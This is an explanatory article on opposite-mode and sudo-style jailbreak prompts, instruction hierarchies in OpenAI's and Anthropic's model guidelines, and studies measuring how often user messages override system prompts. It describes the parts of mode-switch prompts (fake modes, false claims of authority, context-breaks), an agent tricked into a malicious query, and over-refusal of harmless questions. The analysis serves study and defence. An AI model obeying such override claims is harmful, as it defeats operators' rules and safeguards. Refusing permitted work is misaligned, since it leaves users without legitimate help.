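# Opposite-mode and sudo-style prompts: why system-prompt restrictions are more easily overridden than trained-in behaviour

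## Where a chatbot's restrictions come from

In a mode-switch prompt, the user tells a chatbot that it has entered a state where its restrictions no longer apply. Opposite-mode prompts are a type in which the user asks for a second voice that contradicts the chatbot's normal answer. In sudo-style prompts, the user claims special privileges. They are named after the Unix command that runs a program with another user's rights. Both are jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model do what its training or instructions forbid. Users report that these prompts work better against rules that a business has written for its own chatbot than against behaviour that the model's developer trained into it. This seems plausible because a business's rule is text that the model processes along with the rest of the conversation, whereas trained behaviour is a property of the model itself.

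### One sequence of tokens

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which token should come next. A token is a small piece of text, such as "a word or piece of a word" (OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 edition). The software adds each new token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens, the reply depends only on the sequence so far and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in training and that stay fixed while people chat.

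Chatbot software represents a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, usually system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool (the output of programs such as a web search). Before the model runs, the provider's software joins the messages into a single sequence and inserts tags that label each message's role. The application, not the model, sets these labels. But the tags are tokens too, and an operator's rule and a user's demand to drop it reach the model in the same sequence, distinguished only by label and position. How reliably models use the labels is a separate research question.

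The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, that tells the model how to behave in a particular application. The operator, the business or person who built the application on someone else's model, typically writes it. OpenAI calls operators "developers", gives their text a separate developer role, and reserves the system role for messages that OpenAI adds. The model has little means of checking who is sending the messages. OpenAI notes that a developer can send any mixture of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote, and that the model cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer.

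After its first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text, a model will continue any input and has no particular tendency to respond as a helpful assistant. Developers instil that tendency in post-training. They train the model further on example conversations in the tagged format, then reward it for replies that people or other models rate highly, which shifts the weights towards answering as the assistant and in a certain manner. In the same phase, developers teach the model to refuse some requests and to give the system prompt priority over the user.

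### Two places for a restriction

A trained-in restriction is a limit that the developer creates by changing the model's weights. It is present whatever the system prompt contains, even if there is no system prompt. The standard example is refusing to help with biological weapons. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists such help among the absolute prohibitions in its constitution for Claude and uses that document directly in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses.

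An operator restriction exists only as text in the system prompt. In OpenAI's example, the operator of a tutoring application instructs the model to guide students towards an answer without giving it away, and a student asks for the answer anyway. OpenAI wants the model to follow the operator's instruction and keep giving hints. OpenAI's *introducing the model spec*, which announced the first edition in 2024, discusses such conflicts between developer and user under the heading of a "chain of command".

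The tutor is a clear example because the forbidden behaviour is harmless, and nobody trains a model against solving algebra problems. With an empty system prompt, the same model would solve this one at once, and would be right to. The restriction therefore depends entirely on a sentence or two of text and on whatever general habit the model has acquired of putting such sentences above a user's wishes. Deleting the system prompt is the simplest way to tell an operator restriction from a trained-in one, because only the trained-in one will remain.

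Many applications combine restrictions from the system prompt with restrictions from training. A shop's chatbot may be instructed never to explain how to build a weapon, which the model would refuse to do anyway because of its training. If a mode-switch prompt fails to override that rule, the training alone could be the reason, so the failure isn't evidence of how strong the system prompt is.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

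OpenAI published the current edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the fuller account of it in the October 2025 edition is still useful.

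In that account every instruction has a level of authority, which depends on where it comes from.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who may override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | Nobody in the conversation |
| System | The Model Spec, or a system message from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; operators may change the defaults |
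| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and operators; users may change the defaults |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Operators and users, even by implication |

Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages rank below all of these and have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and ranked equal with System. OpenAI then renamed it Root and moved it above System to make clear which parts of the document no conversation can override, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

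OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sorts the Spec's contents more simply, into hard rules and defaults. Hard rules are set at root or system level, and neither operators nor users can lift them. Most are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risk, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI tries to keep them few, arguing that a technology so many people depend on should not limit intellectual freedom without strong cause. Defaults are the model's best guess at what people want when they have not told it. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking for playful insults, which the model should normally provide.

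Some defaults are easier to override than others. A user can override a guideline implicitly, as when asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, one level above guidelines, and OpenAI requires an explicit instruction to override them so that the model does not drift from them because of the mood of a conversation.

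A restriction's authority therefore doesn't depend on whether it is trained in or supplied as text. The habit of not swearing is trained in, but OpenAI wants it to be easy to override. A system message from OpenAI outranks anything an operator writes, even though the model also receives it as text in the sequence. When someone reports that a prompt "overrode the model's training", it matters whether the behaviour was a hard rule or a default that the user was entitled to change.

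OpenAI specifies a procedure for resolving conflicts between instructions. The model should collect every instruction that might be relevant, assign each the authority level of the message or section that contains it, and discard any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. In the tutor example, the rule about hints has developer authority and the demand for the answer has user authority, so the model should discard the demand. The outcome depends on the model keeping track of who wrote each instruction, because if both had come from the operator, the demand would have prevailed as the more recent one.

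A user can also contest the ranking itself instead of just asking for the answer. OpenAI wants the model not to let lower-level content influence how it interprets higher-level principles, whether that content is a command to ignore all previous instructions or a moral appeal. Mowshowitz quotes a related root-level rule from the October 2026 edition, under which the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if someone describes the task as a simulation or a test.

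### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution on 21 January 2026. It is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. The styles differ accordingly. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as a document about character and virtue. Azar likewise reports that Anthropic has shifted from rigid rules to reasoning from principles.

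The two companies largely agree, though, on whose instructions take priority. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators and users, and Anthropic wants it to trust them in roughly that order. Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as a new employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, and follow them without a stated reason as long as a legitimate business might plausibly have one. The constitution gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids any talk of the weather. A sensible employee given this odd-looking instruction would guess that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. Operators get less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do.

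Claude gives users the trust it would give an adult member of the public using the operator's product. Operators can restrict Claude's default behaviour, expand it within Anthropic's policies, and give users some of their own permissions, though never more than they have themselves. Operators cannot remove a few protections for users. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with in the current application, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

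The hard constraints override these adjustable permissions. They are a short list of things that Claude should never do, whoever gives the order. The list includes help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the production of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic asks Claude not to weigh these constraints against other considerations, and to hold firm even against an argument it cannot immediately answer.

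Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of giving more than user-level trust to text in the user's turn that is presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic, unless something confirms its source. This caution applies to requests that would unlock something. If the supposed operator asks Claude to be more careful, for example by not swearing in an application whose system prompt allows it, Claude can simply comply, because it would do the same for an ordinary user. A user who claims administrator rights without support from the system prompt should therefore keep the same permissions as before.

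### Intended and actual behaviour

Both documents describe intended rather than measured behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Model Spec as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and it repeated with the October edition that they fall short. The company usually writes the text for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. In the constitution, Anthropic similarly calls its training methods imperfect and expects parts of Claude's character not to fit the description.

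OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind revisions to the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process can cover every situation that arises in use. A model may also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. The last two reasons are the most relevant to mode-switch prompts, because people who write them are looking for situations that training did not cover. OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that checks models against as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. This gives a broad view of compliance, but a few examples per assertion cannot show how well a rule holds up when a user repeatedly tries to get around it.

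Researchers measure how easily a restriction is overridden by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the restriction forbids. If a tester sends 200 mode-switch prompts to a tutoring chatbot that is told not to give away answers, and it gives away the answer in 50 of the conversations, the rate is 25%. The rate depends on what the tester counts as giving away the answer, since a very generous hint may or may not qualify. It also needs a baseline, because if the tutor gives away the answer in 20% of conversations when students ask in the ordinary way, the attack has raised the rate by only five percentage points. The rate usually describes a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A prompt with a 5% success rate therefore succeeds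 at least once in twenty tries about 64% of the time.

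## What opposite-mode and sudo-style prompts do

Most mode-switch prompts are reusable templates. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides such a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording meant to get past the restrictions, and a payload, the request the user wants answered. People share the exploit with a gap for the payload, so the same text can be used with any forbidden question. A template about a "developer mode" was the most popular on the sharing site JailbreakChat on 9 June 2023, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) lists it as the second most upvoted on 29 November.

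### The parts of a mode-switch prompt

The user usually begins by claiming that the model has another mode, typically one without refusals or warnings. The model will have no record of this mode, so some users explain why, for example by saying that it launched after the model's training data ended. These claims are meant to make a refusal, normally a fitting reply to a forbidden question, inconsistent with the rest of the conversation. A model that continues the text consistently is then more likely to answer.

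The user may also claim the authority to switch the mode on, for example as an administrator or an employee of the developer. A student who poses as the operator of the tutoring chatbot is trying to get the demand for the answer treated as an instruction from the developer rather than from a user.

The user then states that earlier instructions no longer apply. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) calls this a context-break, which is meant to end the trusted instructions so that the model reads whatever follows as new ones. McHugh distinguishes it from privilege escalation, which changes what the model is willing to do. An operator's rule is an obvious target for a context-break because it is earlier text, whereas a trained refusal gives the user no text to cancel. Users who want to get past a trained refusal often claim that the mode also suspends the developer's content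 policies.

An opposite-mode prompt demands both the model's normal answer and the opposite one, which lets the model refuse and comply in the same reply. The tutor, for example, might give a hint as its normal answer and the solution as the opposite. Only the second answer matters to the user, so a tester who counted any refusal in the reply as a failed attack would be wrong. The method is crude, though, because when the normal answer is a correct statement instead of a refusal, its opposite is false.

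Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found opposite-mode and sudo-style prompts among 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. They grouped the prompts by similar wording and named the eleven largest groups. Prompts in the "Opposite" group set up two roles and have the second always oppose the first. Those in the "Advanced" group combine a developer mode with an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false story about why the model has not heard of the mode, and a demand that it make up an answer if it has none. Advanced prompts average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the older "Basic" prompts, which mainly assign the model a character exempt from the rules.

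The contrary voice also affects the tone of the reply. An automated toxicity measure flagged over 13% of replies to "Opposite" prompts, compared with 0.01% for "Basic". Shen and colleagues attribute the toxicity to what such prompts ask for, including profanity and insults aimed at the model's first answer.

### Why "sudo" is only an analogy

On a Unix system, typing "sudo" before a command gives a user new rights only if the sudo program finds them in a list of permissions and, normally, they enter the correct password. The program then starts the command, and the operating system enforces the new rights each time the command tries to open a file.

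A chatbot has no equivalent of the list or the password, so the word "sudo" in a user's message is just more text. McHugh cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that current models have no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Nothing therefore guarantees that a false claim of privilege will fail. If the prompt works, it is because the model continued the conversation as though the claim were true.

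An operator could write a real administrator mode into the system prompt. Anthropic, for example, lets operators pass some of their permissions on to users. But the model could only compare the user's message with the system prompt, unless the application checked who the user was and reported the result in a message that users cannot write.

The analogy also misleads about what the user gains. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaking as the privilege-escalation stage of an attack, but notes that the concept differs from its counterpart in traditional computing. A Unix user without the right permissions cannot read a protected file, whereas a chatbot can already produce the forbidden answer and its restrictions only make it refuse. A successful sudo-style prompt gets past the refusal without adding to the model's abilities.

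Real permissions matter once a model can operate tools. An assistant without access to a customer database cannot gain it from a claim in the chat, because ordinary software around the model controls the credentials. But an assistant can misuse access it already has. McHugh calls this capability abuse and distinguishes it from alignment bypass, which means getting past trained refusals or system-prompt rules. McHugh describes an authorised security test of an account-management system in which several AI agents passed work to one another. The testers' message included false claims that an authorisation override and a diagnostic mode were active. These claims gave an agent a reason to use its existing database access, and it ran a malicious query.

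### Success rates in 2023

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of these prompts in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They combined each of 78 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakChat with 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as fraud and illegal activity. They sent every combination five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged by hand whether each reply broke the policy. Prompts that invoked a sudo mode succeeded in 85.0% of attempts, compared with 87.4% for prompts that gave the model a character to play.

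Both figures overstate how effective the prompts are. In two of the eight scenarios, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, the models answered every time, even when the researchers asked without a jailbreak. Without those two scenarios, the sudo figure falls to 80% (240 successes in 300 attempts) and the role-play figure to 83%.

The 85% figure for sudo also rests on only one or two prompts that people happened to share in early 2023. Under the study's design, each prompt should yield 50 attempts per scenario across the two models. Liu and colleagues report 50 attempts for the whole sudo category, which would mean it holds a single prompt. However, their breakdown by category does not quite fit this design. It shows an overall success rate of 80% for harmful content, while their separate counts for the two models give a combined 59%. If the breakdown covers only GPT-3.5,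 each prompt accounts for 25 attempts and the sudo category holds two prompts. In either case, another sudo-style prompt could have done much better or much worse.

The successes are also hard to attribute to the claim of privilege. Liu and colleagues count 14 of the 78 prompts as privilege escalation, a type that includes sudo mode, appeals to a superior model and simulated jailbreaks. All but one of the 14 also used pretence, usually by giving the model a role. The exception asked the model to simulate a developer mode. Without versions of the same prompt that differ only in the claim of privilege, nobody can tell whether the claim, the role or the combination was effective.

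The study is better evidence about jailbreak prompts in general. In the six scenarios that OpenAI did restrict, GPT-4 gave prohibited content in 8 of 150 attempts (about 5%) when the researchers asked plainly. With the jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 did so 66% of the time and GPT-3.5 83% of the time.

Shen and colleagues tested how long such prompts remain effective. They chose five prompts from each of their eleven main groups and combined each prompt with 390 questions from 13 scenarios that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They tried each combination five times on each of three successive versions of GPT-3.5, making 107,250 attempts per version. They also asked each version the same questions without the prompts.

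| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with plain questions | Average success with a jailbreak prompt | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate for plain questions is high because the models freely answered in several of the scenarios, such as political lobbying. It barely changed over the year, so OpenAI had not made GPT-3.5 more cautious about the questions themselves. But by November, adding a jailbreak prompt made the model much less likely to answer. When the researchers put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the templates that had stopped working, the model refused those too. The template must have triggered this over-refusal, since the questions were harmless.

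Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, but from outside they could not tell whether it was part of the model's training or a separate filter. It evidently depended partly on exact wording, because the prompts worked more often after the researchers translated them into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or inserted random typing errors. Average success rose to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, still well below the level in June. The best prompt reached 86% with errors in a tenth of its words.

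Piet and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which providers use known jailbreaks in training and users then move on to new ones. They trained a detector on one month of jailbreak prompts and ordinary requests from 2023, then applied it to the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This slow drift suggests that most new prompts resembled the old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise them.

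Liu et al. and Shen et al. both took their forbidden questions from OpenAI's usage policy, so they tested restrictions the developer had built in for everybody, and neither tested an operator's rules. Their results show that jailbreak prompts regularly defeated trained-in restrictions in early 2023. Users may still be right that mode-switch prompts work better against a system prompt, but showing that would require testing the same prompts against both kinds of restriction.

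### Later taxonomies and current models

Researchers have since built finer classifications of jailbreaks, and they disagree about where mode-switch prompts belong. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort techniques into seven families according to how they work. They place sudo, administrator and developer modes under privilege escalation, along with claims that someone has already jailbroken the model. They class opposite modes as role play, in the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios. McHugh classes both developer mode and opposite mode as role-play forms of alignment bypass.

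| Part of the prompt | Giarrusso and colleagues | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary voice or persona | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Alignment bypass |
| Claim of a privileged mode | Privilege escalation | Alignment bypass, or capability abuse where an agent has tools |
| Suspension of earlier instructions | Goal conflict | Context-break |

A single developer-mode template can fall into three of the seven families. This makes success rates by family hard to interpret, because one successful conversation may count towards several families.

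Giarrusso and colleagues applied their classification to a contest in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Privilege escalation worked in 11 of 100 conversations (11%) and impersonation in 105 of 696 (15%). Plain requests that used no technique worked in 7 of 110 (6%). With numbers this small, the difference between privilege escalation and plain requests could easily be due to chance.

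In one of the contest's nine tasks, the students had to break an arbitrary restriction that the organisers had written into the system prompt. They succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 14% across all the tasks. This agrees with what users report about system prompts, but the figure covers every technique the students tried, not only mode-switch prompts. Two other tasks, revealing a secret word and leaking the system prompt, also depended on prohibitions in the system prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues single out only the arbitrary restriction as unusually easy, so a rule's place in the system prompt cannot fully explain how easily it is broken.

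The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helps detect jailbreaks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It detected 66% without the taxonomy and 78% with it. The test included no innocent conversations, so it didn't measure how many false alarms the taxonomy would cause.

The broadest evidence on more recent models comes from *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced tester designed. They class personas and false authority as augmentations, which strengthen an attack but do not carry the forbidden request themselves. In July 2026 they used the attacks to request help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They counted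 an attack as universal if it succeeded with more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

No attack met that standard against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 expert-designed attacks, 385 met it against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences between providers are far larger than any the 2023 studies found between types of prompt. Timm and colleagues give no separate success rate for mode-switch prompts. They expect public prompts to work less well when copied word for word, because providers patch attacks that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying techniques. Brodt and colleagues also expect any particular jailbreak to weaken as vendors update their models and filters, though they think the general vulnerability remains.

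A sudo-style template from 2023 will therefore probably fail today if someone pastes it unchanged into one of the better-defended chatbots and asks about weapons. However, developers have worked hardest on weapons and cyberattacks, and providers usually supplement the model's training on these subjects with separate safeguards, such as filters that screen the user's input and the model's output. The same template may still work against the tutor's rule about hints, because a filter that looks for weapons instructions is not designed to block the solution to an algebra problem.

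## How often user messages override system prompts

A student who wants a tutoring chatbot to give away an answer can just ask for it, without claiming a special mode. A system prompt that fails against a plain request offers little protection against a mode-switch prompt. Most of the evidence on operator restrictions comes from ordinary requests like this that conflict with the system prompt, and less comes from deliberate attacks.

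### How a conflict test works

In a conflict test, researchers put one instruction in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, then see which one the reply follows. They prefer rules that a short program can check. For example, if the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five, the program can count the sentences. For rules that counting can't check, such as a ban on a topic, they use another language model to judge the reply.

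The researchers also test how well the model follows the instructions when nothing conflicts with them. Suppose a model told to write at least ten sentences does so 90% of the time when nobody objects, and 45% of the time when the user asks for fewer than five. The 10% of failures without a conflict can't be due to wrong priorities, but the conflict does halve the model's compliance. Some of the other 55% of replies may disobey the user too, since a reply of seven sentences follows neither instruction.

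These tests measure how often user messages override a system prompt. They cannot show whether the same rule would have been harder to override if the developer had trained it into the model, because the researchers did not train such a version for comparison.

### Formatting disputes and claimed authority

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled simple contradictions in instructions about length, language, capital letters and keywords. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules and put each rule of a pair in the system prompt in turn, which made 1,200 prompts. It also included a longer, more realistic version of each prompt.

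With a single rule and no conflict, the models complied between 75% and 91% of the time. When the user message conflicted with the system prompt, average compliance with the system prompt ranged from 9.6% for Qwen-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. On the short prompts, conflict reduced GPT-4o's compliance from 90.8% to 47.0%. When the system prompt added that the model must always follow the rule, GPT-4o's compliance rose to 63.8%. The same addition to the longer prompts raised it only from 35.8% to 40.7%.

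The models also tended to follow some rules over others regardless of rank. When Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message, all six models favoured lowercase over capitals and more sentences over fewer. These tendencies should roughly cancel out in the averages, because each rule was in the system prompt for half of the test. A model that ignored the roles entirely would therefore follow the system prompt in about 50% of the replies that obeyed exactly one rule. Qwen-7B did so in 14% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 24%, so both clearly favoured the user's rule. This may be partly because the user's message came last or because it contained the writing task.

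In a side experiment closer to a sudo-style prompt, the researchers put both rules in one user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. In other versions, they contrasted a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, or a large majority of experts with a minority.

| Model | System prompt over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
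|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Each figure is the share of replies that followed the supposedly stronger source, counting only replies that obeyed exactly one rule. Geng and colleagues conclude that social authority influences models more than the system role does, perhaps because models learn social hierarchies from ordinary text in their first phase of training. This conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini well. But a model that ignores the labels would again score 50%, so Qwen-7B barely responded to the chief executive label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern's rule more often than not. The experiment also did not test a user's claim of authority against a system prompt, which is the conflict a sudo-style prompt creates.

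### Disagreements and attacks compared

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks, covering both ordinary conflicts between instructions and deliberate attacks. In some tasks, the system prompt sets a formatting rule or assigns a job such as extracting verbs, and the user asks for something else, such as a translation. In the adversarial tasks, the system prompt tells the model to grant access only to someone with the right password, and the attacker tries to get in without it or to extract the system prompt that contains it. The remaining tasks place the conflicting instruction in a tool's output.

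To measure how well models perform without a hierarchy, Zhang and colleagues merged compatible instructions into a single user message. GPT-4o averaged 91.9 out of 100 in this setting and 70.0 when instructions conflicted, the highest conflict score of any model. The next best, Qwen-2 72B, fell from 87.6 to 47.8. These averages include the tool tasks, so the scores for the formatting dispute and the attempt to gain access better reflect how often user messages override system prompts.

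| Model | Formatting rule, no conflict | Formatting rule, conflict | Gatekeeper, no conflict | Gatekeeper, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 33.9 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.4 | 35.8 | 97.6 | 36.8 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 25.2 | 99.2 | 23.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 10.8 | 87.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 14.3 | 99.3 | 24.4 |

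GPT-4o withstood most of the attacks but followed the user over the system prompt in about half of the formatting conflicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute its overall lead to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. The type of rule may matter too, since a model acting as a gatekeeper has an obvious reason to refuse a stranger, while a user who wants a shorter answer could be asking for something the operator would allow.

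The scoring penalises a model that answers both instructions or asks which one to follow, so part of each drop comes from attempts at compromise. The gatekeeper scores pool all the attacks, with no separate rate for attackers who claimed a mode or a privilege.

### IH-Benchmark

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) reports a broader test than the early results from 2025. It covers 32 model configurations, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. The researchers, at the security company HiddenLayer, wrote 499 cases in which the user's message conflicts with the system prompt and 299 control cases in which the two are compatible, and ran each case five times. Most of the conflicts involve requests that are harmless in themselves, so that a model's trained refusals would not help enforce the system prompt.

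On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts and passed 96.6% of the controls. If the controls are a fair baseline, conflict reduced compliance by about an eighth. Compliance in conflicts ranged from 56.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 98.5% for GPT 5.4 at a low reasoning setting. Open-weight models averaged 78.6%, ten points below closed models.

The kind of rule mattered as well.

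| What the system prompt restricts | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Details of a tool call, such as its target | 91.5% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness of reported information | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% |

Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. An operator can therefore rely on the system prompt more to keep a chatbot on the subject of cooking than to stop it from using a tool it has access to. Not connecting the tool is a safer way to prevent its use.

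McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the system prompt. In 99 matched cases where the user openly asked the model to break a rule, models followed the rule 78.3% of the time when the prompt simply stated it. Adding instructions to, among other things, ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance to 93.2%. Compliance fell to 85.0% with a still stricter version that also dictated the exact refusal. However, replies had to contain that refusal to pass, so the drop does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

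Users in this test make either a direct or an indirect request. If the system prompt forbids the word "example", the user might directly ask the model to say it, or indirectly ask what "e.g." means and request a couple of examples. Models followed the system prompt slightly more often when the request was direct (85.8%) than when it was indirect (83.1%). For Grok 4.20 with reasoning, the gap was ten points. A direct request makes the conflict with the system prompt visible, and mode-switch prompts are usually very direct.

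Neither form of request involves a claimed mode or special authority. The benchmark includes something like a context-break, but only in tool outputs, which rank below the user. Compliance with this ranking was 75.4% when the injected instruction simply followed the tool's real content, and 69.6% when formatting made it appear to be outside the tool output. It fell to 64.0% when the text also acknowledged the real content and told the model to pause its task. Most models did worse with these changes, but Grok 4.20 with reasoning improved from 50.6% to 77.2%.

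### Why the scores disagree

GPT-4o's average compliance under conflict was 40.8% in the first test, 70.0% in the second and 85.7% in the third. Most of that rise must come from differences between the tests, because the model is nominally the same. A refusal passes in IH-Benchmark when the system prompt only prohibits something, whereas Geng and colleagues required a reply that satisfied the system prompt's rule. Many of IH-Benchmark's system prompts also warn the model about override attempts. Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and in IH-Benchmark the newer GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

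The wider literature is just as inconsistent. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. They warn that policymakers who regulate the text of system prompts may get a false sense of control over what models do.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 41 conflicts over format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some the user, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence on larger models, but Geng and colleagues had earlier found no reliable benefit from size, since GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

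### Where reasoning models go wrong

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examines why models obey the wrong instruction, which a compliance score does not show. It studies reasoning models, which write out a line of thought, called a trace, before they reply.

They begin with a formal definition. Every message *m* has a privilege level ℓ(*m*), and the levels have a fixed order:

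system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool

A message may contain instructions, data or both, depending on the conversation. An email that asks for a project's release date is only data if the user wants a summary of the inbox. If the user wants the model to answer the email, the same words become a request to disclose the date. Let *I*(*C*) be the set of all instructions in a conversation *C*, each with the level of the message it came from. The instructions that the model should follow, called the active set, are then

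*A*(*C*) = *I*(*C*) minus every *i* for which some *j* in *I*(*C*) conflicts with *i* and has a higher level.

In the tutoring example, this removes the student's demand for the answer. A sudo-style claim does not change this result, because it changes the message's text but not its level. Unlike OpenAI's procedure, the formula does not resolve conflicts between instructions at the same level.

A model can fail to do this at any of three stages. In an identification failure, the model omits or misstates a relevant instruction in its trace, as when the tutor overlooks the rule about hints. In a resolution failure, the model mentions the instructions in its trace but picks the wrong one, for instance because it assigns a message the wrong level. A sudo-style prompt that worked as its author intended would cause this failure. In a realisation failure, the model reaches the right decision in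 its trace but breaks the rule in its reply.

To see which stage fails, Kariyappa and Suh took formatting disputes and gatekeeper attacks from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting message. They ran 541 formatting cases and 1,860 attacks at each length on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A judge model then read the traces of the failed replies. The researchers treat these traces as useful but imperfect evidence of what the tested model computed.

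Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially over formatting. In formatting conflicts with no inserted exchanges, Qwen mostly failed at resolution. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to identify the system prompt's rule at all. Gemma shifted in the same direction but failed less often. Under attack, Qwen still failed mostly at resolution, while Claude failed mostly at realisation. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. When the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode, the model noted in its trace that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

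A smaller experiment suggests a possible fix. The system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange, and never after eight. Yet it could still detect the conflict. When the researchers asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered almost perfectly regardless of how many exchanges had been inserted.

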